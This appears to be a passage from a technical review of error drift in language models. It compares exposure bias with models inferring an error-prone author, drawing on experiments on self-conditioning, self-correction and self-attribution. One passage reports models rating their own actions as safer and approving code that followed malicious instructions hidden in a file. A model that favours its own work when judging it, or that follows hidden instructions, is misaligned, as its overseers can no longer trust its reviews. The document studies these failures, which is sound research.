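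## Experiments that change what the earlier text says

A direct way to study drift is to edit a model's prefix and see how the continuation changes. The experimenter keeps the model and sampling settings fixed, replaces some of the earlier text with better or worse text of the same length, and counts the errors that follow.

Both explanations predict that errors in the prefix lead to more errors, because they make the prefix unfamiliar (exposure bias) or because they are evidence of a writer who makes errors (auto-suggestive delusion). To see how strong such evidence can be, suppose that 95% of the people who write out sums get 1% of them wrong, and that the other 5% are careless and get 30% wrong. A perfect predictor then starts with an expected error rate of about 2.5%. After one wrong sum,

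P(careless | error) = 0.05 · 0.30 / (0.95 · 0.01 + 0.05 · 0.30) ≈ 0.61,

and the expected error rate rises to 19%. This is right if a person wrote the sum, but the rate rises just as much after a wrong sum of the model's own.

After a correct sum, the expected error rate falls slightly, to 2.0%, so the average over many runs stays at 2.5%, as the martingale property requires. If average accuracy falls with length, something other than delusion must therefore be the cause. This argument does not apply to planted errors, because the experimenter decides how many there are.

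### Self-recovery

Early experiments of this kind cast doubt on exposure bias. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer on Wikipedia and gave it four kinds of prefix: human text, the model's own text, human text with the words shuffled, and random words. The model's continuations looked about as good after its own text as after human text. Given 120 shuffled words from an article about an Australian air force officer, the model went back to writing readable sentences about wing commanders. The researchers called this self-recovery.

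They then scored the continuations for quality and diversity, and divided the score after human prefixes by the score after the model's own. A ratio of 1 means it makes no difference who wrote the prefix. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 and did not clearly grow with length. With shuffled prefixes, one of the quality ratios was between 1.06 and 1.10. When the model wrote some text of its own after the shuffled words before scoring began, the loss in quality shrank, whereas compounding errors should have made it grow.

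A continuation can be good prose and still not fit its prefix, so He and colleagues also tested next-word predictions. Because the correct probabilities for human text are unknown, they used text from a 16-layer network in its place and trained a 4-layer network on it. The small network's prediction error was at most 3% larger on its own text than on the large network's text, but almost 90% larger on shuffled text. Human raters found similarly small differences. After 60 words, they rated continuations of human prefixes 3.61 out of 5 for quality and continuations of model-made prefixes 3.59. For consistency with the prefix, the scores were 3.93 and 3.80.

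The researchers acknowledge that these tests would find no exposure bias in a model that picked words without using the prefix, however bad its text was.

More recent models also recover from many planted errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) put an error into one step of correct step-by-step solutions and had the model continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error 45% of the time, openly corrected the error 27%, and carried it through to a wrong answer 28%.

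Whether a model's own earlier replies harm its later ones can depend on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models over 36 turns of radio traffic, with a history containing either their own earlier replies or the correct ones. Averaged over all prompts, a history of correct replies did not significantly improve the main measure of similarity to the right reply. But under one overly detailed prompt, models given their own replies got worse within ten turns and never recovered. Once a model had answered with a bare acknowledgement, it became more likely to do so again.

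### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from He and colleagues with a measure based on the imitation-learning bounds. Let e be the model's average loss per token, relative to an expert, on the expert's text. Let R be its total loss over T tokens of its own text. Then

excess accumulated error = (R − Te) / (Te) · 100%.

It is zero if the model predicts as well on its own text as on the expert's. At the T² limit, it would be (T − 1) · 100%, or 49,900% for a 500-token text.

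The researchers had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. The expert was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. The excess was 61% with greedy decoding and 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable. It was 39% with sampling at temperature 1 and 25% at temperature 1.2. The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so the total loss grew faster than length, although it stayed far below the T² limit. The loss on human text, the usual measure of a language model, had a correlation of 0.9997 with e but only 0.40 with the loss per token on the model's own text.

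Decoding settings explain only part of the disagreement with He and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1 and found an effect of at most 3% rather than 39%. Length may explain more of it. An excess that grows in proportion to length and reaches 39% at 500 tokens would be about 4% at 50. But He and colleagues also tried prefixes of 80 and 100 words, and the effect did not grow.

Arora and colleagues also measured distance differently from the earlier study. They used log(q/P), which has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the total. The earlier study's distances have a maximum, which limits the effect of such tokens.

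The most important difference between the two studies may be the expert. In the earlier study, the large network had generated the training text, so its probabilities were correct by definition. Arora and colleagues' expert only approximates a Wikipedia writer. It also learned by teacher forcing, so it may predict badly after GPT-2's stranger passages, and some of the excess may come from the expert's own error. Together, the two studies suggest that compounding in ordinary prose is mild and shows up mainly over hundreds of tokens.

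Neither study could have detected a delusion, because the expert network treats GPT-2's words as human writing, just as GPT-2 does. If the prefix credits a paper to Maxwell, both networks predict what someone who believes this would write next, and their shared mistake cancels out. Excess accumulated error is therefore a fairly pure measure of exposure bias.

The measure is still in use in 2026, mostly in distillation, which trains a small student model to match a larger teacher. The teacher serves as the expert, which suits the measure because the student is meant to match it, but a teacher can also predict badly on a student's text. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) found a lower excess when the student also matched the teacher's intermediate layers, even though it never trained on its own text. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*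 (2026) applies the measure to step-by-step reasoning, and *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applies it to models that handle images as well as text and reports that exposure bias persists.

### Translation outside the training subject

In machine translation, the source sentence remains available throughout generation, which should keep the output related to it. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on medical texts and tested it on medical texts, computing texts, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Human raters counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but had nothing to do with the source. For example, the system translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." The hallucination rate was 1%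 to 2% on medical texts and 33% to 35% on the others.

To see why, they compared the probabilities the system gave to the words of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. Outside medicine, the correct translation was more probable only for the first few words. After that, both were about equally probable, so a system that had begun the wrong sentence would tend to continue it. On medical texts, the system also relied heavily on its own earlier words, but it gave the right opening a much higher probability and so seldom began a wrong sentence.

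The same pattern explains why a more thorough search for the most probable translation can give worse results, which had long been a puzzle. When the system kept 50 candidates instead of one, hallucinations rose from 27–28% to 37–39%. With more candidates, the search is more likely to keep a wrong opening past the first few words, after which the mistake doesn't lower the output's probability any further.

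Wang and Sennrich then continued training with minimum risk training, which samples several translations from the model and makes those closest to a human translation more probable, so the model trains on its own output. The rate of hallucination on text outside medicine fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another. They concluded that exposure bias contributes to hallucination. How much it contributes is uncertain, because minimum risk training also changes the goal of training from predicting single words to producing good sentences.

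Delusion may also have contributed. If a person had written "Do not", those words would be fair evidence that the text was a medicine leaflet. But the German sentence already shows what the text is about, so a system that processed it correctly would have little left to infer from its own words. Delusion could do harm here only because the system processed unfamiliar German poorly.

### Self-conditioning

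To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues used their running-total task, in which a model adds one number per turn. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the total had changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong.

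With no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows a loss from length alone. Larger models lost less, and the largest ones without thinking (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. With more wrong answers in the history, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Self-conditioning increased with model size, although larger models also had more accuracy to lose.

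Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it was given only its most recent turns, and the shorter the history, the better it did. This works because the task requires only the latest total from the history, whereas most tasks require more. Cutting the history also shortens the input, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to removing errors. Asking models to check their previous total before continuing gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window.

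Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents on multi-step tasks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of opinion.

### Thinking models

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition in the running-total task. These models were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting other models to write out their steps did not prevent self-conditioning.

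Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or it may help that the prefix no longer contains the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model that ignores its earlier totals has to add up the whole list again, so errors in those totals cannot affect the new one.

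Thinking models do score lower when the prefix contains failed attempts at the problem they are working on. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested this with problems from a high-school mathematics contest. Qwen3-32B scored 98.8% on problems from 2024 with no failed attempts in the prefix, 67.5% with one and 56.9% with two. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 90.6% to 68.8% with one, while Nemotron-32B lost less than 8 percentage points even with two. Reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to protect a model from errors in its prefix. In the running-total task, the models were probably protected because they did not use the earlier answers.

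How often thinking models recover from their own failures also depends on the task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), they recover two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on some tasks where step-by-step calculation helps, but less often on a test of logical reading.

### Errors carried forward

Long tasks can fail in ways that look like self-conditioning but are not. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 ledger records one at a time, with thinking turned off. The model had to number each record, copy its code and add two figures, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Its answers stayed in its history. In 20 runs on each of two machines, the model never misnumbered a record, and errors in copying and adding stayed rare. But errors about duplicates became 9 times as frequent after step 200 on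 one machine and 12 times as frequent on the other.

Much of this increase came from length and the design of the task. Duplicates 150 or 300 steps apart can only occur late, and the model missed them more often than duplicates that were close together. It also began to report new codes as duplicates, perhaps because it had seen so many. The increase remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this left just five late errors on each machine.

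Serval then changed one of the model's own answers to make its record number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message stated the correct number, all 20 runs returned to it, usually after one step. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, where irrelevant text before every message made the model lose count, Serval gave one reminder after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, five never recovered and four recovered but later went wrong again.

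A count that stays 10 too high is one error carried forward. Each answer still adds 1 to the last, so every later turn would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. The count isn't clear evidence of delusion either, because the model's task was to continue from its previous number. Serval notes that the model could have trusted that number, applied a rule of adding 1, or continued a pattern.

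### Three readings of self-conditioning

Self-conditioning could come from unfamiliar prefixes, from inference about an error-prone author, or from copying. The prefixes in the running-total task are only subtly unfamiliar, because a wrong total has the usual format and looks out of place only to a reader who has worked out the right one. Larger models usually handle unusual text better, yet self-conditioning did not shrink with size. This is some evidence against exposure bias, but it is not decisive, because even a very large training set may contain few conversations with dozens of wrong sums in a row.

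We would expect the size result if models infer an error-prone author, because larger models are better at picking up such clues. Sinha and colleagues give a similar explanation. They compare self-conditioning to learning a task from examples in the prompt, and describe the drift as one towards "a personality that makes errors". But inference about an author cannot explain why average accuracy per turn fell over time in the runs without planted errors, since delusion alone would have left the average unchanged. In smaller models, accuracy loss from long input could account for the fall.

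Copying has a known mechanism in transformers. Components called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more probable. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they make "B" more probable. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is why a model with a complete wrong solution in its prefix is still more likely to produce that solution's words, even when a correction follows it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes earlier work that found heads that copy false answers from examples in a prompt.

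Simple copying cannot produce self-conditioning in the running-total task, because each wrong total is normally a new number. A model could copy a rule instead. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* proposes a mechanism, similar to an induction head, that infers a function from examples, such as addition with every answer off by one. But if the planted errors follow no rule, the only pattern left to continue is that answers tend to be wrong, and a model continuing that pattern is hard to distinguish from one imitating an error-prone writer.

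Copying is a better explanation when a model repeats the same answer, as with the bare acknowledgements in air traffic control. Such replies are normal on the radio, so an unfamiliar prefix is an unlikely cause. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers in a model's earlier turns and found that models could go wrong even on problems they had been confident about. The correlation between the success rate on a problem without wrong answers in the prefix and the success rate after two of them was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. A model that weighed the wrong answers against its own knowledge should have kept most of its accuracy on easy problems, so the GPT-4.1 result fits copying better than inference.

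Planted errors may also exaggerate how much a model's real errors lead to more. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) extends Gumaan's work on failed tool calls to games. A record of a failed move made the model more likely to play that move if it would not otherwise have chosen it. When the model already favoured the move, the record made a repeat less likely, though repeats were still common. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors, and often repeated a mistake just after recognising it.

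In the running-total task, the most natural explanation is that the model infers that the author is error-prone. But the evidence does not rule out exposure bias, because every history full of planted errors is also an unusual text. An experimenter can test between the two explanations by attributing the same wrong totals to a different speaker without changing the words. If the totals then did less harm, that would favor inference about the author over exposure bias.

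## Experiments that change who is said to have written it

A base model cannot discount its own words, because nothing in the prefix marks them as its own. Chat conversations, however, contain markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking, similar to the separate symbols for observed and generated tokens that Ortega and colleagues recommended. A chat model could therefore learn that a user who names Maxwell probably knows who the author is, while its own mention of Maxwell is not evidence of authorship.

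A model doesn't learn this from the markers alone. Human experts or stronger models often write the assistant's side of training conversations, and they usually know the answer. A model trained on such conversations could learn that statements in the assistant's turn are especially reliable, which would make the delusion worse.

Experimenters can keep the words and sampling settings fixed and change only who seems to have written the words. This comes closest to directly testing the delusion account, because exposure bias predicts little change if the words are about equally familiar from either speaker.

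### Seeing one's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked language models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, the same question twice. Each question named a city and gave two possible latitudes. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or had "xx" in its place. It also contained advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another model. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%.

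The first answer contains no new information, because the model can work it out again from the question. Yet Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in only 13.1% when it was visible. With the first answer visible, Gemma never changed it unless the advice contradicted it. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, calculated from the probabilities of the two answer letters, by 0.21. Justifying a rise from 75% to 96%, for example, would require agreement from an independent source that is right eight times out of nine.

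Other models behaved similarly. OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer in 42.6% of cases when that answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. After blank advice, GPT-4o changed its answer in 35.2% of cases when it was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. But after contrary advice, it changed its answer more than 80% of the time whether or not the answer was visible.

The models could have produced these results by repeating whatever letter was in the prompt. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers is even, a question it always got right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not just repeating the letter. The models could also favor any information in the prompt over facts learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and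 listed their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed its answer about half as often when its first answer was visible (17.2% against 33.2%).

Finally, they told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was not. This is further evidence against copying, since Gemma could have copied the same letter here too.

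### The facts or the speaker

The disappearance is awkward for the delusion account in its usual form. If Gemma treated its answer as evidence about the city, an answer from another competent model should have been at least as convincing. Suppose that Gemma is 75% sure of an answer and that an independent model, also right 75% of the time, gives the same one. The probability should then rise to

0.75 · 0.75 / (0.75 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.25) = 0.90.

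The rise would be smaller if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, but it should still occur. Gemma's own answer should produce no rise.

The results are better explained if Gemma infers something about the speaker. In ordinary conversation, a person who answers "b" will usually say "b" again when asked a second time, whether or not it is right. A model that predicts this speaker's next words will therefore repeat its own answer. Somebody else's answer doesn't help it predict what this speaker will say.

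| Explanation | Own answer visible | Another model's answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about the facts | Fewer changes | Fewer changes, if the other model seems competent |
| Inference about a consistent speaker | Fewer changes | No effect |
| Copying | Fewer changes | Fewer changes |
| Exposure bias | Little effect | Little effect |
| Result for Gemma 3 12B | 13.1%, against 32.5% without the answer | 33.2%, against 31.3% without the answer |

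The way the researchers measured confidence supports the same conclusion. The probability that the next token is "b" is a prediction of what the speaker will say, and it can rise without any change in what the model's predictions imply about the city. A follow-up question whose answer depends on the latitude, such as which of two cities is further north, could show whether those implications have changed too.

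Kumaran and colleagues also attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. This is close to auto-suggestive delusion, but if it explained the effect, another model's answer should have served as a proxy too.

Gemma may still have been making an inference about the facts, because the prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and Gemma may have treated its answer as worthless for that reason. Gemma did use the advisers' answers, whose accuracy the prompt gave, and even overreacted to them. When it could not see its own answer, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. The experiment would be more decisive if the prompt attributed the first answer to a model with a stated accuracy of 75%.

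Inferring a consistent speaker can still be a delusion, because Gemma's first answer may have been sampled from nearly even probabilities, with no settled opinion behind it. The false belief would then be about the speaker, not the city. This would explain why a model sticks to an early mistake better than it explains why the model would rely on that mistake for other purposes.

### The self-correction blind spot

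In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, revised 2026), Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the error was "The answer is 3." The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended the reply there.

Tsui measures the difference as

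blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn).

If a model reaches the right answer after 60% of errors in the user's turn and 21% of errors in its own, its blind spot is the difference divided by the first figure, or 65%. Dividing this way accounts for errors the model could not have corrected in either turn. The test problems ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics, and some of the errors came from solutions models had written. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models.

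Tsui cautions that the speaker and the position in the conversation change together in this design. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and the error is the obvious thing to address, whereas when the error is in the model's own turn, it continues a reply that may already look complete. People usually stop once they have given an answer, so a model could end its turn for that reason, without inferring anything about who was right. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by always asking for the second answer in a new turn.

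An experiment on the models' internal activity suggests that position matters. Tsui averaged the difference in activity between the two conditions, then shifted the activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards the pattern for user errors. This generally made the models correct more of the errors in their own turns, and a shift measured on one set of problems also worked on the others. With the largest shift, Llama sometimes produced the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error. The shift therefore seems to have changed how the model represented its place in the conversation as well as who had spoken.

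Adding the word "Wait" after the error was a much simpler change and had a larger effect, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word barely moved the models' activity along the direction that separates the two speakers, so it probably works in some other way. Because every problem in the benchmark contains an error, these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

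### Why both explanations can claim the training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five widely used collections of training conversations, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from the collection with 30, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0%. Most of the test problems were about mathematics, but more than 98% of the training examples were not, so the model had learned to correct itself rather than learned the answers.

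Exposure bias predicts this result. The original training conversations rarely contained an assistant's error followed by a correction, so the model had almost no practice in continuing from an error until the new examples provided it.

The delusion account also predicts this. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model's own working makes the stated one nine times less likely than the other. In training, statements in the assistant's turn were right 99% of the time, and users' statements 60% of the time. A model that weighs both its working and the statement as evidence would give the stated answer a probability of 92% if the assistant wrote it, but only 14% if a user did. Adding training examples in which the assistant often gets its first attempt wrong would lower the first figure. If the assistant's statements were right only 60% of the time, that figure would also be 14%.

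However, no plausible degree of trust in the assistant could justify concluding that 1 + 1 = 3. Inference about the facts can therefore hardly explain why Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 83% on the trivial problems before the extra training. Inference about the speaker can explain it, because the assistant in ordinary training conversations almost never takes an answer back. On this account, the word "Wait" is strong evidence of a speaker who does take answers back. On the exposure bias account, "Wait" works by turning an unfamiliar prefix into the familiar beginning of a correction.

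Results from Qwen3 models give slightly more support to the explanation that models infer who is speaking. Markers in the prompt turn the same network's written-out thinking on or off. The 14-billion-parameter version reached the right answer on 84% of problems with thinking on, 12% with thinking off, and 87% with thinking off and "Wait" added. The network had clearly learned to continue from errors, so a general lack of practice cannot explain the 12%. The markers may instead affect whether it predicts a speaker who reconsiders. But exposure bias could still be specific to one format, and thinking also gives the model room to solve the problem again.

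### Snowballing from real errors

A planted error may be one that the model would never have made. Zhang and colleagues' snowballing experiment was an early version of the comparison that used real errors instead. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in a new session, whereas the models Tsui tested caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when these were presented as a user's.

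The tasks partly explain the difference. Besides asking about prime numbers, Zhang and colleagues asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Their follow-up questions pointed to the false claim, for example by asking whether a named senator went to that college, while the models Tsui tested had to find the error themselves.

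A new session changes the attribution and also removes the "Yes" or "No" that the claim was meant to support, so the experiment cannot show whether the model's commitment came from the speaker label or from the words. The right answer to every follow-up question was no, so a tendency to say no would inflate a model's score. But GPT-4 had no such general tendency, since it wrongly answered yes to more than half of the senator and flight questions.

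Zhang and colleagues give a reason why the first word is so often wrong. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, and theoretical results suggest that this is not enough to decide in one step whether a large number is prime or whether two cities are connected. The opening "No" is therefore partly a guess, much like the model's choice of box in prize-or-frog. A person who writes "No" and then explains has usually worked out the answer beforehand. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, the models got every senator question right and made errors on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions.

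*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures snowballing in longer factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In the largest model, it was 2.85 times as likely. Some of this effect comes from topics that the models had learned nothing about. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratios were 1.08 for the smallest model and 1.71 for the largest.

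Like self-conditioning, this effect grows with model size, which is some evidence against exposure bias. But nobody edited the answers, so two neighbouring claims may both be wrong because they concern the same obscure detail. A ratio can also rise because the baseline error rate is lower. An increase from 50% to 64% gives a ratio of 1.28, while an increase from 10% to 28.5% gives 2.85, even though it is only slightly larger in percentage points.

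### Rating one's own work

*Self-Correction Bench* changed who a planted error was attributed to, but the tested model had never written the error itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied the attributed speaker and the actual author separately. Ten models rated the correctness or risk of code and of actions such as forwarding an email. The code or action appeared in either an earlier assistant turn or a user message, and its actual source was either the model rating it or another model or person.

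Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the assistant's turn. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. Ratings of incorrect code rose, while ratings of correct code hardly changed. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the effect.

Telling a model that it had written an action in the user's message had almost no effect, which complicates the results of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that telling Gemma another model had written its answer removed the effect they were measuring. The two results are compatible if a model relies mainly on the turn markers to identify who wrote a text. Gemma's prompt referred to the answer "above", so the answer probably stayed in the assistant's turn, where the marker implied that Gemma had written it, and the statement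 about another model cancelled that implication. A statement may be able to cancel the implication that a model wrote a text but not to create it.

The other finding is that the bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and much weaker or absent when the assistant's turn contained someone else's work. This is harder to explain by labels, because if only the label mattered, the bias would have been equally strong in both cases. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own work in some way. The finding also means that experiments with planted text can underestimate how much a model favours what it wrote itself.

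*Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did not vary who a judgement was attributed to, but it shows how strongly an earlier judgement can influence a speech model. In streaming systems, a model labels the emotion in each short piece of speech, and the system puts that label into the prompt for the next piece. For each of 120 recordings, the researchers gave the model Qwen2-Audio each of six possible previous labels in turn. Its accuracy fell from 72.5% without a label to 30.4% with one, and it adopted 71% of the wrong labels. They also tried ten alternative prompts, seven of which told the model to ignore the label, but it still adopted more than 59% of the wrong labels under every prompt.

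The label influenced the model most when the recording was hard to judge, as it should if the model weighs the label against the sound. Using the label this way would be reasonable up to a point, because a speaker's emotion often lasts from one moment to the next. But the model adopted a wrong label between 5% and 98% of the time depending on the emotion, and the rates would not vary this much if it relied equally on all earlier judgements. Liu and colleagues distinguish the effect from exposure bias because the label changes how the model interprets the same recording. The effect isn't clear evidence of delusion either, since the researchers chose the labels and did not test whether a label from another system would have influenced the model as much.

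### Recognising inserted text

A model could treat its own words as interventions only if it could distinguish them from words that someone else put in its turn. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models react differently to the two. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token. They had Llama-3.1-70B process its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. Its entropy was much lower on its own answers, especially in the assistant's turn. Each of the other models also had its lowest entropy on its own text. The base version of Llama showed no such gap.

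The gap was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. In OLMo-3, it first appeared when the developers trained the model on example conversations, and at that stage only in the assistant's turn. Later training on people's preferences extended it to text in the user's turn and text without markers.

Here, a model's recognition of its own text goes with greater certainty. If the model discounted its own words, they would not make it more certain, at least about the facts. This recognition may not require any notion of self, because G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. That signal is usually low for a model's own text, and artificially lowering it made the next predictions more certain.

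They also found that chat models often choose a topic before writing the first word. When asked to think of a food, the assistant version of Llama named the same one far more consistently than the base version did. If the researchers started the answer with "Haggis is", Llama's output had higher entropy than when the prompt had asked about haggis. Llama could also report that somebody had started the answer for it. When the researchers replaced its stored representation of the open question with that of the question about haggis, Llama instead reported that nobody had.

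These plans matter for the delusion account because a plan is a hidden variable that shaped the model's words. If a model has already settled on a topic or an opinion, its first sentence is good evidence of what it will say later, and staying consistent with that sentence is not a delusion. But a plan to name Maxwell gives the model no new information about who wrote the paper.

Models can also move away from inserted text without identifying it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as independent or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other choice into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the text was its own, it identified 9% to 35%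 of the insertions and never denied writing text that was its own. With a more explicit prompt, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

Whether a model identified an insertion had little to do with whether it returned to its usual preference. When the insertion was in an earlier turn, Claude returned to its preference without identifying the insertion in 28% of cases, and identified it but went along with it in 4%. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude more likely to identify it, but had little consistent effect on its final choice, which depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed Claude's preference. A stable preference can therefore override the tendency to stay consistent with earlier text, although Wang and colleagues had selected the questions on which preferences were most stable.

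Models recognized their own writing less reliably in realistic transcripts. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to accept a transcript as their own if the attempt had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages. When the researchers replaced an assistant turn and asked models only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the change.

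## What changes to training repair

When a change to training reduces drift, the result favors one explanation over the other only if the other predicts that the change would fail. Training on examples of self-correction, for instance, shrank the self-correction blind spot, but both explanations predict this. Developers designed most remedies to fix exposure bias, and few of their tests rule out that the remedies worked by reducing delusion instead.

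The main remedies differ in the target they train the model to predict once the prefix contains a token the model generated. That target can come from the recorded text, from an expert, or from an expert who has information the model lacks.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling to give a model practice with its own mistakes. At each position during training, the program adds the true token to the prefix with probability ε, as in teacher forcing, and otherwise adds a token drawn from the model's own prediction. The model then predicts the next token, and the loss compares this prediction with the next token of the original text, whichever token was added to the prefix.

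A model's early predictions are close to random, so ε starts near 1 and falls over time. It can fall in a straight line or exponentially, but in the main experiments it followed the curve

ε = k / (k + exp(i/k)),

where i is the number of training steps so far and k sets the speed. With k = 1,000, ε stays above 0.99 for the first 2,300 steps, passes 0.5 at about step 6,900 and is down to 0.04 by step 10,000.

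In early tests, scheduled sampling raised an image-captioning model's score from 89.5 to 92.1 on a standard measure of how well captions match human ones, and the researchers won a captioning competition with it in 2015. It also improved a network that analysed the grammar of sentences. But when they replaced true words with random ones instead of the model's own, the captioning score still rose to 90.9, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the mistakes being the model's own. A network that used its own words throughout training scored only 49.7, which Bengio and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of learning the task that way.

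### Why the objective is inconsistent

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, found a more basic fault in scheduled sampling. Its training objective, unlike that of teacher forcing, is inconsistent, which means that even a flexible enough model with unlimited data may not end up with the true probabilities.

Two-token texts are enough to show this. Suppose that half of the training texts read "good morning" and half read "thank you". With teacher forcing, the model learns that "morning" always follows "good". In scheduled sampling, the program may take the text "thank you" and replace "thank" with the model's own sample, "good". The target is still "you", so the model now trains to write "you" after "good". The sample has nothing to do with the text it lands in, so "morning" and "you" follow a sampled "good" equally often. If the model already gives the first token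 its correct probabilities, the best prediction for the second is

Q(x₂ | x₁) = ε · P(x₂ | x₁) + (1 − ε) · P(x₂).

At ε = 0.5, the model writes "morning" after "good" 75% of the time, and a quarter of its texts read "good you" or "thank morning". At ε = 0, half of them do. In longer texts, the model would eventually predict each word from its position alone. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling had won the competition because training stopped well before this point.

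Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, looked for this effect in real systems by measuring how much each prediction depended on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. Systems trained with scheduled sampling relied less on the translation so far than teacher-forced ones did. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because the system's own words may be wrong, while the source sentence is always right.

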